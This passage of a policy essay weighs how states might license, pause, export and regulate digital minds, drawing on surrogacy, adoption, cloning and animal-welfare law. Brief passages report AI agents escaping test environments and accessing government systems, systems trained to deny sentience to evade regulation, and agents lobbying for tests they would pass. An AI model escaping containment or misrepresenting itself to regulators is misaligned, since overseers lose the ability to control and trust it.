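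A pause would therefore mainly burden the creator, who would lose the mind's work. It would also give the authority time to find out what the mind was and how its creator had treated it. If the authority paused a mind because it might be dangerous, it could make amends to the mind later. Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose saving the states of early AI systems that people have to restrict for safety, so that people can compensate them once the danger has passed.

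Pausing a digital mind can harm it, because people it knew may die and a project it cared about may fail in the meantime. The bigger risk is that nobody ever restarts the mind, which would be hard to distinguish from deleting it. Storing a terabyte costs about $20 a month at typical cloud prices, and a paused mind cannot complain, so officials would have little reason to hurry.

Embryos, unlike children, can be paused, and UK law limits how long they can stay frozen. People may generally store embryos for their own treatment for up to 55 years, but they must renew their consent every ten. An order pausing a digital mind could likewise lapse unless the authority renewed it publicly. A clinic must let embryos perish when permission to store them ends, but a mind whose pause order lapsed should restart, under a trustee if its creator was unfit.

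A provider that obeyed an order to "switch off" a digital mind could destroy the individual even while keeping the weights, because an ordinary shutdown usually discards the running state. To prevent this, the authority would have to order the provider to save the state first.

According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, British MPs have proposed similar powers for safety, which would let a regulator pause high-risk training and suspend services whose risks cannot be controlled. The committee also heard that some models cannot be reliably recalled once they have been widely copied. A pause order would have the same weakness because it could stop copies in Britain but not those abroad.

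### One amnesty, thousands of copies

A parental order covers one child, or sometimes twins. If a government legally recognised an unlicensed mind by its weights, a single decision could cover 100,000 copies in the country, including some that officials did not know existed.

Announcing an amnesty in advance would encourage developers to create more digital minds before the deadline, and unlike surrogacy agencies, they could create thousands in a day. In the earlier example, renting an eight-chip server cost $576 a day. If each server hosts a hundred minds, a developer could rent 1,000 servers for the day of the amnesty and create 100,000 minds that qualify for $576,000, or $5.76 each.

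The obvious precaution is to set the cut-off date in the past. The main American amnesty for unauthorised immigrants, passed in 1986, covered people who had lived in the country since before 1982. For digital minds, a company can change the dates in its own logs, so the authority would need evidence that the developer could not easily alter, such as a cloud provider's bills.

A state offering an amnesty would also have to decide whether the recognised minds may copy themselves. Bostrom and Shulman argue that reproductive freedom needs different rules for beings that can copy themselves quickly and cheaply. A state that guaranteed everyone an income would have to limit digital reproduction soon, whereas human population growth would become a problem only in the very long run. If one mind and each of its copies made a new copy every 14 minutes, there would be 1,024 minds after 2 hours and 20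 minutes, provided there was enough hardware to run them. Recognition should therefore protect a mind's continued existence without giving it a right to copy itself.

### Passing the test at the border

All of this assumes that officials can distinguish a digital mind from ordinary software. Saad warned that developers might remove whatever feature officials test for, and *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* points out that a law against arbitrary deletion would give them a reason to do so. A border check would be especially easy to cheat, because a company could import a system without the feature and restore it in an update.

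"Indicator tampering" is the essay's name for a different tactic, influencing the choice of test. A company could fund research that favoured a convenient indicator, or lobby for that indicator. AI agents that are not digital minds might also seek the protections by pushing for a test they would pass. An amnesty would give some developers a reason to influence the choice too, since they might want ordinary software to count as a resident.

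The essay suggests "epistemic engineering", which means building systems whose moral status is easier to judge, and this could help minds that cross borders. If one country bases moral status on consciousness and another on the capacity for desire, they will disagree about a system that has only one of the two but agree about a system that has both or neither. A licence could require a mind to have both or neither before it crossed a border, but the essay offers the idea only as a toy example, and nobody knows how to build a system to that specification.

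### Sending a mind to a state that protects it less

Surrogacy offers little guidance on exporting a mind, because intended parents normally bring the baby to their home state and raise it under that state's child protection laws. A company could instead obtain a licence at home, satisfy the inspectors, and then move the mind to a country that allows experiments its home country forbids. Cohen's example of a resident child taken abroad for genital cutting is closer, but that child has to leave home, while a company could keep one contented copy of a mind at home for the inspectors and mistreat another abroad.

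Farm animals provide a better precedent. In 1990 the UK banned veal crates, stalls so narrow that a calf cannot turn round. Farmers continued to export calves to European countries where crates were legal. Animal welfare campaigners asked the government to stop this trade, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 1998 that it could not. The EU already had common standards for keeping calves, and a member state could not block exports because it preferred stricter ones. A member state that licensed digital minds could likewise be unable to block their export if the EU had adopted weak common rules. In 2024, after leaving the EU, Britain banned the export of live cattle, sheep and pigs for slaughter or fattening.

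A creation licence could instead set conditions on export. The recipient might have to accept inspections, make no further copies and return the mind when the project ended. A useful model is the HFEA's rule that British clinics may not export gametes for a use that would be unlawful in a British clinic. But the conditions would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that already has the file.

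Encryption could make such promises easier to enforce. The sender would encrypt the weights, and a server at home would release the key only to approved chips running approved software, for perhaps a month at a time. If the recipient broke the conditions, the home authority could refuse to renew the key. The mind would stop running, so the penalty for the recipient's misconduct would fall on the mind too. Researchers have also broken this kind of protection when they had physical access to the machines, as a foreign recipient would.

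Inspections abroad would be difficult because host companies have trade secrets to protect. Bostrom and Shulman imagine using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the hardware, report whether anything criminal was happening, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that both sides could check how it worked. A host might accept this more readily than a visit from a foreign official. But nobody has built such an inspector, and creating one would presumably require a licence.

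Even if a company said that the mind had agreed to go, an export authority would have to check the conditions in the destination, whatever the mind said about them. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI that can give informed consent should not work without it, but they warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard because developers could design minds to agree to bad treatment, then copy the most compliant ones in huge numbers.

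Alternatively, the home state could hold the creator responsible for how the mind was treated in any country. Australia is considering an offence with a similar structure, though its purpose is to protect people. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a proposal to prosecute the developer of a model that behaves harmfully if the developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A welfare version would apply to harm done to the mind, and a creator that had checked the recipient carefully would have a defence.

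The authority could also demand a deposit for every exported copy and keep the money if inspectors found mistreatment. If mistreatment saved the company $300 per copy and inspectors detected one case in five, the deposit would have to exceed $1,500 to make mistreatment unprofitable.

Neither measure would help much after a theft. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping or human trafficking, whereas the law today would treat the company as the victim. Publishing the weights would defeat export conditions, since anyone in any country could download them. Strangers could then create new minds of the same kind, although publication would not necessarily send an existing individual abroad, because the weights don't include its memories. A licence would probably have to forbid publication.

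A digital mind might also move itself across a border. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reports that AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems in 2026. A creator's duties would then have to include keeping the mind in the place its licence specified. The country where it turned up would have to decide whether it was an intruder, a fugitive from mistreatment or both, and a pause would give officials time to find out.

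### American states that deny personhood to AI

At least three American states have laws against legal personhood for AI, which settle part of a travelling mind's status there. Idaho passed one in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law is the most relevant to migration, because it forbids public bodies from recognising legal personhood in AI as well as from granting it. The law applies the same ban to animals, plants and bodies of water.

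An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient for all legal purposes and barring them from owning property, managing companies or marrying. The humans and companies behind the systems would remain responsible for any harm the systems caused. The bill is not known to have become law.

Suppose one country recognised a digital mind as a person, and the mind then moved to a data centre in Salt Lake City. It might still own a bank account in the first country, but in Utah it could not sue the data centre for switching it off. Whoever owned the machine and the weights would probably be free to delete it. Children born through surrogacy can be in a similar position when one country recognises their legal parents and another does not. Lawyers call this a "limping" status.

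An American court would not have to follow the other country's decision. The US Constitution generally requires states to honour one another's court judgments, but not the decisions of foreign governments. Under this rule, the Supreme Court made Alabama accept an adoption in 2016 that a Georgia court had granted to a woman's same-sex partner. If a court in another US state recognised a digital mind in a judgment, Utah might have to accept parts of that judgment, but nobody has tested this.

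A state can deny digital minds personhood and still protect them. Utah's law also rules out personhood for dogs, yet torturing a dog is a crime there. Utah could therefore punish cruelty to digital minds without changing its personhood law. The Ohio bill would make such cruelty much harder to punish, because a prosecutor could hardly prove that someone had made a legally non-sentient system suffer.

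Supporters of these laws reasonably want to stop companies from blaming their software for the harm it does. But the laws could attract developers who want complete control over a digital mind. Such a developer could get a licence in a strict country and then rent machines in Utah.

### When only the work crosses the border

A developer may be able to leave the mind in a foreign data centre, where it can answer letters, write software or keep customers company over the internet. Only the mind's output then reaches the developer's home state, so authorities there have no machine to inspect.

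The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU, and it also applies when a system's provider and user are both outside the EU but its output is used inside. According to the preamble, European firms could otherwise avoid the Act by hiring someone abroad to run a high-risk system and send back the results. A bank in Lyon would be doing this if it had a foreign company assess its loan applications with such a system. Most foreign makers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU for officials to deal with.

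The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but does not address the welfare of AI systems. A developer could comply with it while running thousands of suffering minds in another country. However, the Act does set a precedent for regulating how a model was made. Makers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and according to the preamble, this should apply wherever they trained the model. A future law could similarly require the developer to have had a creation licence.

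Australia's plans are less definite. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the duties that the government announced on 10 November for the most advanced AI companies operating there. Companies would have to secure their systems, manage serious risks, give independent evaluators access, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt when the standards changed. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government has not published a draft law or a start date, nor has it said whether the rules would apply based on a company's compute, revenue or model capabilities. Whether a small developer with one unusual system had to comply would depend on which of these the government chose.

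The parliamentary committee that suggested using overseas safety institutes for models trained offshore also said evaluators should have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman. That access would put them in a good position to notice how a company treated a digital mind, but their job would be to look for dangers to people. A welfare rule would need to make them responsible for assessing that treatment too, and give them an accepted way to do it.

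The EU has used access to its market to protect animals. Since 2013 it has banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, even if the tests took place abroad. Sellers must keep a file on each product, recording any animal testing by the manufacturer or its suppliers. A similar file could show which systems produced a piece of work and under what licence.

The cosmetics ban also has a gap that digital minds would widen. In 2016 the European Court of Justice held that if companies test ingredients on animals to sell them in other countries, the ban applies when they use the results to prove the product safe in the EU. A company can therefore test on animals for another market and sell the same product in Europe, provided it proves safety there by other means. A developer could divide its business in a similar way, using ordinary software for customers in strict countries and unlicensed minds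 for everyone else.

Trade law might allow countries to ban work done by unlicensed digital minds. When Canada and Norway challenged the EU's ban on seal products, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted in 2014 that public moral concern about the seals' suffering could justify such a ban, but objected to how the EU applied its exceptions, which favoured some hunters over others. The WTO's agreement on services, which would probably cover most AI work sold online, has a similar exception for public morals. But Europeans broadly agree that seals can suffer, and a government defending a ban for the sake of digital minds would find it harder to show that its public was concerned.

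A government could close the gap by excluding any company that runs unlicensed minds anywhere, but only if its market were large enough. In the invented example from earlier, a copy of an unlicensed mind abroad earned the developer $900 more than the best system it could lawfully run at home, which did work worth $500. Suppose the developer runs 100,000 copies and 30% of its business is in the strict country. If the country bans only the work of unlicensed minds, the developer serves customers there with ordinary systems, uses 70,000 minds for the rest and gains $63 million before fixed costs. If the country excludes the whole company, the developer also loses 30,000 × $500, or $15 million, which still leaves it $48 million better off.

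If *s* is the strict country's share of the business, excluding the company works only when:

*500 × s > 900 × (1 − s), so s > 64%*

Few companies sell 64% of their work in one foreign country, and Australia would account for a far smaller share of most companies' sales. Piper Alderman reports that the Australian committee heard evidence of the opposite problem, that foreign governments and suppliers can restrict Australia's access to advanced models. A large developer might leave the Australian market rather than follow a strict rule. Australia could also lose business as a host for data centres. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) notes that the government has promoted the country as a prime location for them.

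Bostrom and Shulman warn that the most ethically concerned countries could fall behind if they regulate themselves too heavily. A market-access rule partly avoids this, because foreign sellers have to meet the same conditions as local ones. But it does not help local developers who sell abroad, where competitors could still offer the cheaper work of unlicensed minds.

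## Agreements between states

A single strict country can rarely force a foreign developer to give up unlicensed minds, because it buys too little of the developer's work, but several countries acting together might. Surrogacy has posed the same problem for longer. Governments have discussed one treaty that would make them recognise each other's decisions about parenthood and another that would abolish surrogacy, but neither exists. They have got further with a treaty on adoption, and their prohibitions on cloning people and editing heritable genes have mostly held so far.

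### The Hague Conference's parentage project

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), which has 93 members, drafts treaties on whose courts and laws govern cross-border matters. It began research on parentage and surrogacy in 2010, and its governing council set up a group of experts in 2015. EAPIL (2022), a European association of specialists in private international law, published the group's conclusions. The experts saw an "urgent need" for a binding convention on legal parentage in general, plus a separate protocol on international surrogacy. Most of them preferred two texts because states that ban surrogacy might refuse to negotiate one text covering both.

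The council asked for a single text anyway, because it did not want to treat children differently based on how they were born. Delegates from 25 members met five times between 2023 and 2025. Their final report, HCCH's *WG on Parentage / Surrogacy* (2025), contains a draft convention with square brackets around the words they could not agree on. The council repeated almost every year that the work neither supported nor opposed surrogacy, according to the HCCH chronology of the project.

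Under the draft, member states would accept each other's court decisions about who a child's parents were, without a new court case. The French couple in the *Mennesson* case had such a decision from a Californian court. But the draft did not cover parenthood based only on a birth certificate, so it would have done little to help couples coming home from Ukraine or Georgia.

The convention would not have required any state to permit surrogacy. A state could refuse recognition if, for example, the surrogate had been trafficked. It could also declare that it would recognise only parents with a genetic link to the child, or only arrangements without improper financial gain. A reservation would let it refuse every surrogacy case. Each state could also choose which other members to apply the convention with. If 25 states joined, there would be 300 pairs, and either state in a pair could decline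 to apply the convention with the other.

### Where the delegates divided

Some delegates wanted the convention to set conditions, such as the surrogate's free consent and a minimum age. They thought couples would then know in advance what they had to do, and surrogacy might improve worldwide. Others wanted to leave conditions to national law and let each state pick partners whose courts it trusted. They objected that refusing recognition penalises children for what adults did before the children were born. They also disliked having a registrar check, perhaps years later, facts that a foreign judge had already examined.

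The second group was right about the timing, because a condition that officials check after the birth comes too late to protect the surrogate in that case. Later couples may also doubt that anyone will enforce it, as with the English rule on payments.

One member, which the HCCH report does not name, would not accept any mention of surrogacy in the text because even a list of safeguards might seem to legitimise it. The campaign group Alliance VITA makes the same objection in *The Hague Conference has ended the international convention on surrogate motherhood*, arguing that a treaty that regulates the effects of surrogacy accepts surrogacy in principle.

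The reservation was meant to keep such states in the convention, but it removed much of the reason for having one. Children most need help in countries that refuse to recognise their parents, and those countries are the most likely to use the reservation. Some delegates also pointed out that the draft was stricter than their own law. Their courts could still have recognised parents under that law, so families there would have lost nothing, but would have gained little.

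The delegates could not agree whether to move to a Special Commission, the meeting at which governments negotiate the text of a Hague convention.

### Suspended or closed?

At its meeting of 3 to 6 March 2026, the council decided "not to advance to a Special Commission at this stage" and added that the issue "may be revisited at a later stage", according to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026). It told its staff to monitor legal developments and report before its 2028 meeting.

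The working group has finished, nobody is negotiating and there is no date for starting again, but the Hague Conference's council kept the draft for reference in case it returns to the subject. This is not quite a suspension, as the law firm Louisa Ghevaert Associates calls it, or an abandonment, as the bioethics institute IEB describes it in *The Hague Conference*.

Celis (2026), in *A few takeaways from the Conclusions & Decisions of the HCCH*, considers the project over except for the monitoring. She also points to a precedent for its return. In 2018 the council dropped its work on protection orders, which are court orders to keep violent people away from their victims, and used the same phrase about revisiting the issue. It resumed that work in 2026. Surrogacy may have to wait longer, because few governments object to protection orders in principle. The news site El Balad reports that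 Michael Hellner, who chaired the working group, blamed a lack of political will in remarks to the Guardian.

### The European Commission's proposal

The European Commission proposed a similar rule for the EU in December 2022, accompanied by an *Impact Assessment Report* (2022). If one member state had established who a child's parents were, the others would have to accept it, including for children of same-sex couples and children born to surrogates. Families could show officials in any member state a European Certificate of Parenthood. Documents from outside the EU would not count, so a Ukrainian birth certificate alone would still not be enough.

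Most EU laws need the support of a large majority of governments, but family laws need the support of all of them, and the European Parliament only advises on them. Any government that rejects surrogacy or same-sex parenthood can therefore block the regulation. Legal scholars were still writing about it as a proposal in July 2026.

A group of nine or more willing EU states could go ahead without the rest, as one did on divorce law in 2010. But the states that stayed out would probably be the ones that now refuse recognition, a problem the Hague reservation also had.

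### The declaration for a moratorium

On 22 June 2026 Italy, Chile, Cameroon and the Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, held an event in Geneva to launch a declaration against surrogacy. In a speech there, Italy's family minister said the declaration would commit its signatories to support an international moratorium and begin work on a legal framework "to abolish surrogacy worldwide" (Roccella, 2026, *Intervento della Ministra per la Famiglia, la Natalità e le Pari Opportunità*). Italy had not published the declaration's text when ZENIT News (2026) carried a campaign group's account of the launch.

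Abolitionists start from the same facts as the Hague delegates. At an earlier event in New York, Roccella argued that differences between national laws foster reproductive tourism and shift the risks from one country to another, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The Hague delegates wanted to protect families from those differences, but she wants to remove the differences by banning surrogacy everywhere. She also insists that children already born keep their full rights.

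The moral argument for abolition is that surrogacy uses a woman as a means and makes a child the subject of a transaction, whether or not the woman is paid. The Holy See's representative in New York added that many surrogates cite economic need and that wealthy women rarely carry children for others. He doubted that the industry could survive if poverty ended. He also warned that relatives may press a woman into unpaid surrogacy.

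Opponents of abolition reply that an adult woman can decide for herself to carry a child for someone else, and that a state can protect her with independent advice, medical care and a right to change her mind. A ban would also remove the only way many gay men, and women without a womb, can have a genetic child. Where surrogacy continued illegally, a surrogate who was cheated could not go to the police without revealing her own involvement.

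In Britain, some women volunteer as surrogates for little more than their expenses, but too few to meet demand. This suggests that if poverty ended, surrogacy would continue on a much smaller scale. The shortage of volunteers supports the Holy See's suspicion about the paid market. However, the fact that some women do volunteer counts against the claim that only desperate women become surrogates.

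Reem Alsalem, an independent expert who reports to the UN on violence against women, asked states to define motherhood in biological terms. ZENIT News quotes the answer from Ireland, which spoke for 26 of the 27 EU member states. Ireland said that international human rights law contains no such definition and that a narrow one could encourage discrimination. Italy dissented. Deseret News (2026) describes Ireland as resisting stricter global rules on surrogacy, which is misleading because the quoted words are about the definition of motherhood. The 26 include France and Germany, which both prohibit surrogacy, so support for the statement does not show that a government wants surrogacy to be legal.

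EU governments agree that the worst cases of surrogacy should be punished. A 2024 directive added the exploitation of surrogacy to the forms of human trafficking that member states must punish, but leaves each state free to allow or ban surrogacy otherwise.

A moratorium among the declaration's four sponsors would hardly affect the market, because none of them is a major destination. The ban announced by Georgia's ruling party would affect far more births. Paraguay, which co-sponsored the New York event, told the meeting that it had no surrogacy law, no records and no settled position. Such countries matter to both sides because agencies have repeatedly moved to countries without surrogacy rules.

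### The fertility societies' draft standards

Doctors have tried to agree on standards without waiting for governments. In May 2026, four professional bodies for fertility specialists presented draft minimum standards for surrogacy at a congress in Beijing. The four were ESHRE in Europe, ASPIRE in the Asia-Pacific region, their American counterpart and an international federation. According to ASPIRE's *Move towards global consensus guidelines on surrogacy with mounting concerns* (2026), the draft covers trafficking, the surrogate's consent and support, the child's welfare and the intended parents' capacity to raise a child. Members still had to comment before the four bodies could adopt it.

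The societies can agree on this more easily than states can, because their members already accept that surrogacy may go ahead. Their standards could help an honest clinic turn away a bad broker. But membership is voluntary, brokers need not belong, and a society cannot close a clinic. Abolitionists also object to professional standards for the same reason they object to the Hague draft.

### Adoption needs approval from both countries

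The Hague Conference's 1993 convention on intercountry adoption requires both countries to agree to an adoption before it can proceed and the child can move. Each country names a central authority, which may delegate some of its work to accredited agencies. Officials in the child's country must establish that the child can be adopted and consider finding a family there first. They must also check that the necessary consents were given freely and without payment, and that the mother gave hers after the birth. Officials in the adopters' country must check that the adopters are suitable and that the child may enter and live there permanently.

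In return, every other member must recognise an adoption certified under the convention, with a narrow exception for public policy. Adopters therefore have a strong reason to follow the procedure, and more than a hundred states have joined. The Hague Conference excluded such adoptions from its surrogacy project so that couples could not use a new treaty to avoid the adoption convention.

Intercountry adoptions worldwide peaked at about 45,000 in 2004 and have since fallen by about 90%. American families adopted about 23,000 children from abroad in 2004 and 1,275 in 2023. The Hague Adoption Convention cannot explain the whole decline, since American adoptions began falling four years before the United States joined in 2008. Guatemala stopped new adoptions at the end of 2007 after brokers bought or stole children, Russia barred American adopters from 2013, and China ended nearly all foreign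 adoptions in 2024.

Some of the demand moved to other countries, as it did in surrogacy. American adoptions from Guatemala fell from about 4,700 in 2007 to almost none by 2010, while those from Ethiopia, which had not joined the convention, rose from about 1,250 to 2,500. That increase replaced at most about a quarter of the adoptions lost from Guatemala. Ethiopia banned foreign adoptions in 2018.

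Some of the rest may have moved to surrogacy, as Karen Smith Rotabi and Nicole Bromfield argue in *From Intercountry Adoption to Global Surrogacy* (2017). Australia's figures are consistent with this, since intercountry adoptions there fell from 434 in 2004–05 to a few dozen a year while overseas surrogacy grew. But surrogacy also grew because clinics improved, prices fell in some countries and more gay couples wanted children. Nobody has shown how many of the parents who used surrogacy would otherwise have adopted.

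The adoption procedure would be hard to apply to surrogacy. It is designed for a child who already exists and needs a family, and it prohibits payment for consent. In surrogacy, the adults arrange for a child to exist, and the surrogate agrees before conception. Money remains a difficult issue even in adoption. In March 2026, a Hague working group was still finishing its guidance on the financial aspects, 33 years after governments agreed on the convention.

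### Cloning and heritable gene editing

No cloned baby is known to have been born in any country, although no binding global treaty bans human cloning. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research as well. Britain and other countries that allowed such research refused. In 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, with 84 states in favour and 34 against. A regional treaty banning human cloning has applied in part of Europe since 2001.

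Heritable gene editing has produced three known children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed in 2019. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed them.

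The table compares these techniques with two that people have obtained abroad.

| Technique | How well it works | Main alternative | Result of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | Routine | Adoption, which is now scarce | Markets moved to other countries |
| Mitochondrial replacement | Some healthy births | Donor eggs | A New York team transferred an embryo in Mexico |
| Heritable gene editing | Unpredictable | Testing embryos and choosing a healthy one | Three known births, none known since 2019 |
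| Reproductive cloning | Very poorly in animals | Donor eggs or sperm | No verified birth |

Technical difficulty seems to be the main reason no human clone is known to have been born. The scientists who made Dolly the sheep used 277 eggs to get one lamb. In 2018, a Chinese team reported two surviving cloned monkeys from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogates. Hardly anyone would volunteer for a human pregnancy with those odds, and few people want a clone. The United States has never passed a federal ban, though the FDA claims authority over any attempt, and nobody is known to have succeeded there either.

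Technical difficulty does less to explain why nobody is known to have repeated He Jiankui's use of gene-edited embryos to start pregnancies. He used widely available tools, so others could probably have followed him. The threat of prison may have stopped them. Professional norms had not stopped He, even though scientists had widely condemned such pregnancies before 2018, and several foreign researchers who knew of his plans did not raise a public alarm. Those norms may be stronger now that scientists have seen what happened to him. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos, but scientists and his government objected, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy.

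Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead of edited, so nobody knows how well the ban would hold up under strong demand. The companies that hope to sell embryo editing will challenge the ban if they make the technique reliable.

### A treaty on digital minds

No treaty on creating digital minds is known to exist or to be under negotiation, so the prospects for one are a matter of argument. Negotiators would first have to agree on what a digital mind is. Definition is easier for adoption and cloning, because the adoption convention covers people under 18 and a laboratory can tell whether a baby is a clone. A government that believes no program can be conscious could sign a strict treaty on digital minds in good faith and then require no licenses, because it would not consider any program a digital mind.

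A treaty could instead list the features that bring a system under its rules and let members update the list. Similarly, members of the main treaty on trade in endangered species can add a species by a two-thirds vote, and any member may opt out of that entry. Such a list would give governments something definite to enforce, but developers could try to get around it, as Saad warned about indicators.

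States that agree a being can suffer may still not sign a treaty to protect it. Nearly all governments accept that cows feel pain, yet no worldwide treaty sets binding rules on how farmers treat them.

Governments that would prohibit digital minds and governments that would license them might both agree not to build a system for the purpose of making it suffer. If the first group insisted on a total ban, they could lose that agreement, as happened with cloning at the UN. However, a treaty limited to deliberate cruelty would not cover the more likely danger, that companies mistreat minds through indifference or without realising they have made any.

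Compliance would be harder to verify than for any of the fertility techniques. He Jiankui's experiment involved pregnant women who had to see doctors, and it left hospital records and three children, whereas a developer controls the records that a digital mind leaves. Checks on chips and cloud providers could help inspectors find large computations, but not identify minds. Professional discipline would also be weaker, because AI engineers, unlike doctors, need no licence that they could lose.

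The adoption convention is a better model for moving an existing mind than for creating one. The sending country would check how the developer had treated the mind, the receiving country would accept responsibility for its welfare, and other members would then recognise its status automatically. Adoption officials can enforce their rules because a child needs a visa. A developer could send a mind's file without permission, so the agreement would have to rely more on recognition as an incentive to comply.

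A treaty could also combine its members' markets. In the earlier invented example, with 100,000 copies, a gain of $900 per unlicensed mind and a loss of $500 for each copy's excluded work, exclusion worked only if the market made up more than 64% of the developer's business. Suppose three members account for 30%, 20% and 15%:

*All three exclude it: 35,000 × $900 − 65,000 × $500 = −$1 million*

*The smallest leaves: 50,000 × $900 − 50,000 × $500 = +$20 million*

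The smallest member decides whether the treaty works, because the developer gives up its unlicensed minds if that member stays and keeps them if it leaves. The developer could offer that member a new data centre in return for leaving. A treaty would be safer with enough members that it would still work if one left.

Current talks on AI do not appear to cover any of this. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Nothing in the announced plans concerns the creation or welfare of digital minds. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Hague Conference has told its staff to keep monitoring AI, automated contracts and digital payments as part of its work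 on the digital economy.

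## Six licence designs tested on one case

No treaty on digital minds is close, so a state that wanted to license their creation would at first have to act alone. It could design the licence in several ways, which are easier to compare when applied to the same company. The case below is invented, so any conclusions drawn from it rest on argument.

A company has its office in a home state that requires a creation licence. It doesn't apply for one. Instead it rents 100 servers in a host state that has no such rule, sends its model's weights there and starts 10,000 digital minds, 100 on each server. Its engineers manage them from its office. The minds answer letters for businesses, and 60% of their work goes to customers in the home state. Two years later the company asks to move all 10,000 to a data centre in the home state.

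At the prices in the earlier example, each mind brings in $900 more than the best system the company could lawfully run at home. That comes to $9 million for 10,000 minds, or $8.5 million after set-up costs of $500,000. We assume for now that everyone agrees these systems are digital minds.

### A licence for acts on home territory

The UK's fertility licence works like this, since it binds only clinics at British addresses. The company has started no minds at home, so for two years it needs no licence and home inspectors have no power to inspect its work. It needs a licence only when it wants to start the minds on a home server.

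Lawmakers could try to extend the rule by treating a command an engineer types in the home state as an act in that state. That would catch the company as described, but the company could instead hire a contractor in the host state to type the command, so the rule would mostly catch companies whose lawyers hadn't suggested this.

If the authority refuses the later request, the company loses little, because the minds keep working abroad. They have whatever protection the host country gives them, which may be none.

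### A licence that follows the creator abroad

If the licence binds residents and their subsidiaries wherever they act, the company breaks the law on the first day. Its office and bank accounts are at home, so a court can collect a fine. If the chance of a conviction is one in four, the fine has to exceed $34 million, or $3,400 per mind, to outweigh the $8.5 million gain.

A company that moves its headquarters before it starts creating digital minds would escape the law. A foreign rival that sells the same work to the same customers would also escape it, so the law could take business from domestic companies without reducing the number of minds.

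Investigators at home would have to prove what happened in a foreign data centre. Saad's proposal in *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* might help. Developers would be liable for mistreating digital minds, and the penalty would depend on how likely the system is to merit moral consideration, how many copies there are and how badly the developer treats them. Independent evaluators would estimate all three. Developers might also have to carry insurance.

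An insurer that might have to pay for mistreatment abroad would want to see the company's logs before selling it a policy, so it would help detect mistreatment. If we drop the assumption that everyone agrees what these systems are, it also helps to weight the penalty by the probability that a system is a mind. A system with a one-in-five chance of being a mind could attract a fifth of the full penalty. This suits civil liability better than criminal law, because a criminal court must either convict or acquit on a charge.

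### A licence enforced through compute suppliers

The 100 servers contain 800 chips, enough for a cloud provider to notice, but the home state may have no power to make a foreign provider report the order. Without that power, the state would need some control over the chips themselves.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme called offline licensing. A chip would need a cryptographic key to do a fixed amount of work, and would then shut down or slow down until its operator obtained another key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar licence with a time limit, which an authority could revoke by not renewing it. The two proposals have other aims, such as making stolen chips less useful and controlling very large training runs.

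Neither kind of chip could detect a digital mind, but key-controlled chips would let an authority act against a particular developer for conduct the chips cannot detect. They would therefore help to stop a company that somebody had already identified, but would do little to find one.

They could also do a lot of damage. The cloud provider holds the chips and may rent the same ones to a hospital next month, so refusing it keys would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. When the keys ran out, the company would lose income and the 10,000 minds would stop, perhaps for good if nobody had saved their running states.

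The United States is best placed to enforce a licence through chips because it has the most influence over them, but its government has shown no sign of wanting one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites an American executive order that says nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. Congress could still pass a law, but for now the United States is more likely to host the company than to stop it.

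### Conditions on entry and market access

The home state can also control what the company sells, regardless of where the minds run. The EU's AI Act does something similar for outputs used in Europe, as the European Commission's *Recital 22* explains. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* points out that the rule on outputs covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. Lawmakers who copied the rule would have to state whether a digital mind is a system or a model.

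If the home state bans the work of unlicensed minds, the company can serve its home customers with ordinary systems and keep 4,000 minds to serve customers elsewhere. It still gains $3.1 million after set-up costs, so going abroad would have been profitable even if the company had expected the ban.

A tax could have the same effect as a ban. Saad suggests taxing models according to the indicators of moral status they show, with higher rates for systems more likely to be minds. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres give companies a reason to move their computing to places with lower taxes, and notes that consumption is harder to relocate. A tax of more than $900 on each mind's domestic sales would remove the reason to use minds for domestic customers, wherever the servers were.

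Market regulators would have to find out what had written the letters. The company could claim that ordinary software had written them, and asking the minds might not help. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes "AI silencing", in which developers train a system to deny that it is sentient, possibly to avoid regulation. Officials considering the later request for entry would face the same problem, but they would at least be dealing directly with a company that wanted their approval.

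Because the ban takes effect after the minds exist, it also leaves 6,000 of them without customers. The company would have to keep paying for servers that earned nothing, and would probably switch the minds off. In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, Saad mentions "legacy protections" for minds that already exist when a state returns to preventing new ones. A market rule could include something similar by letting existing minds continue to work for their own upkeep.

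### Registration and approval of overseas creation

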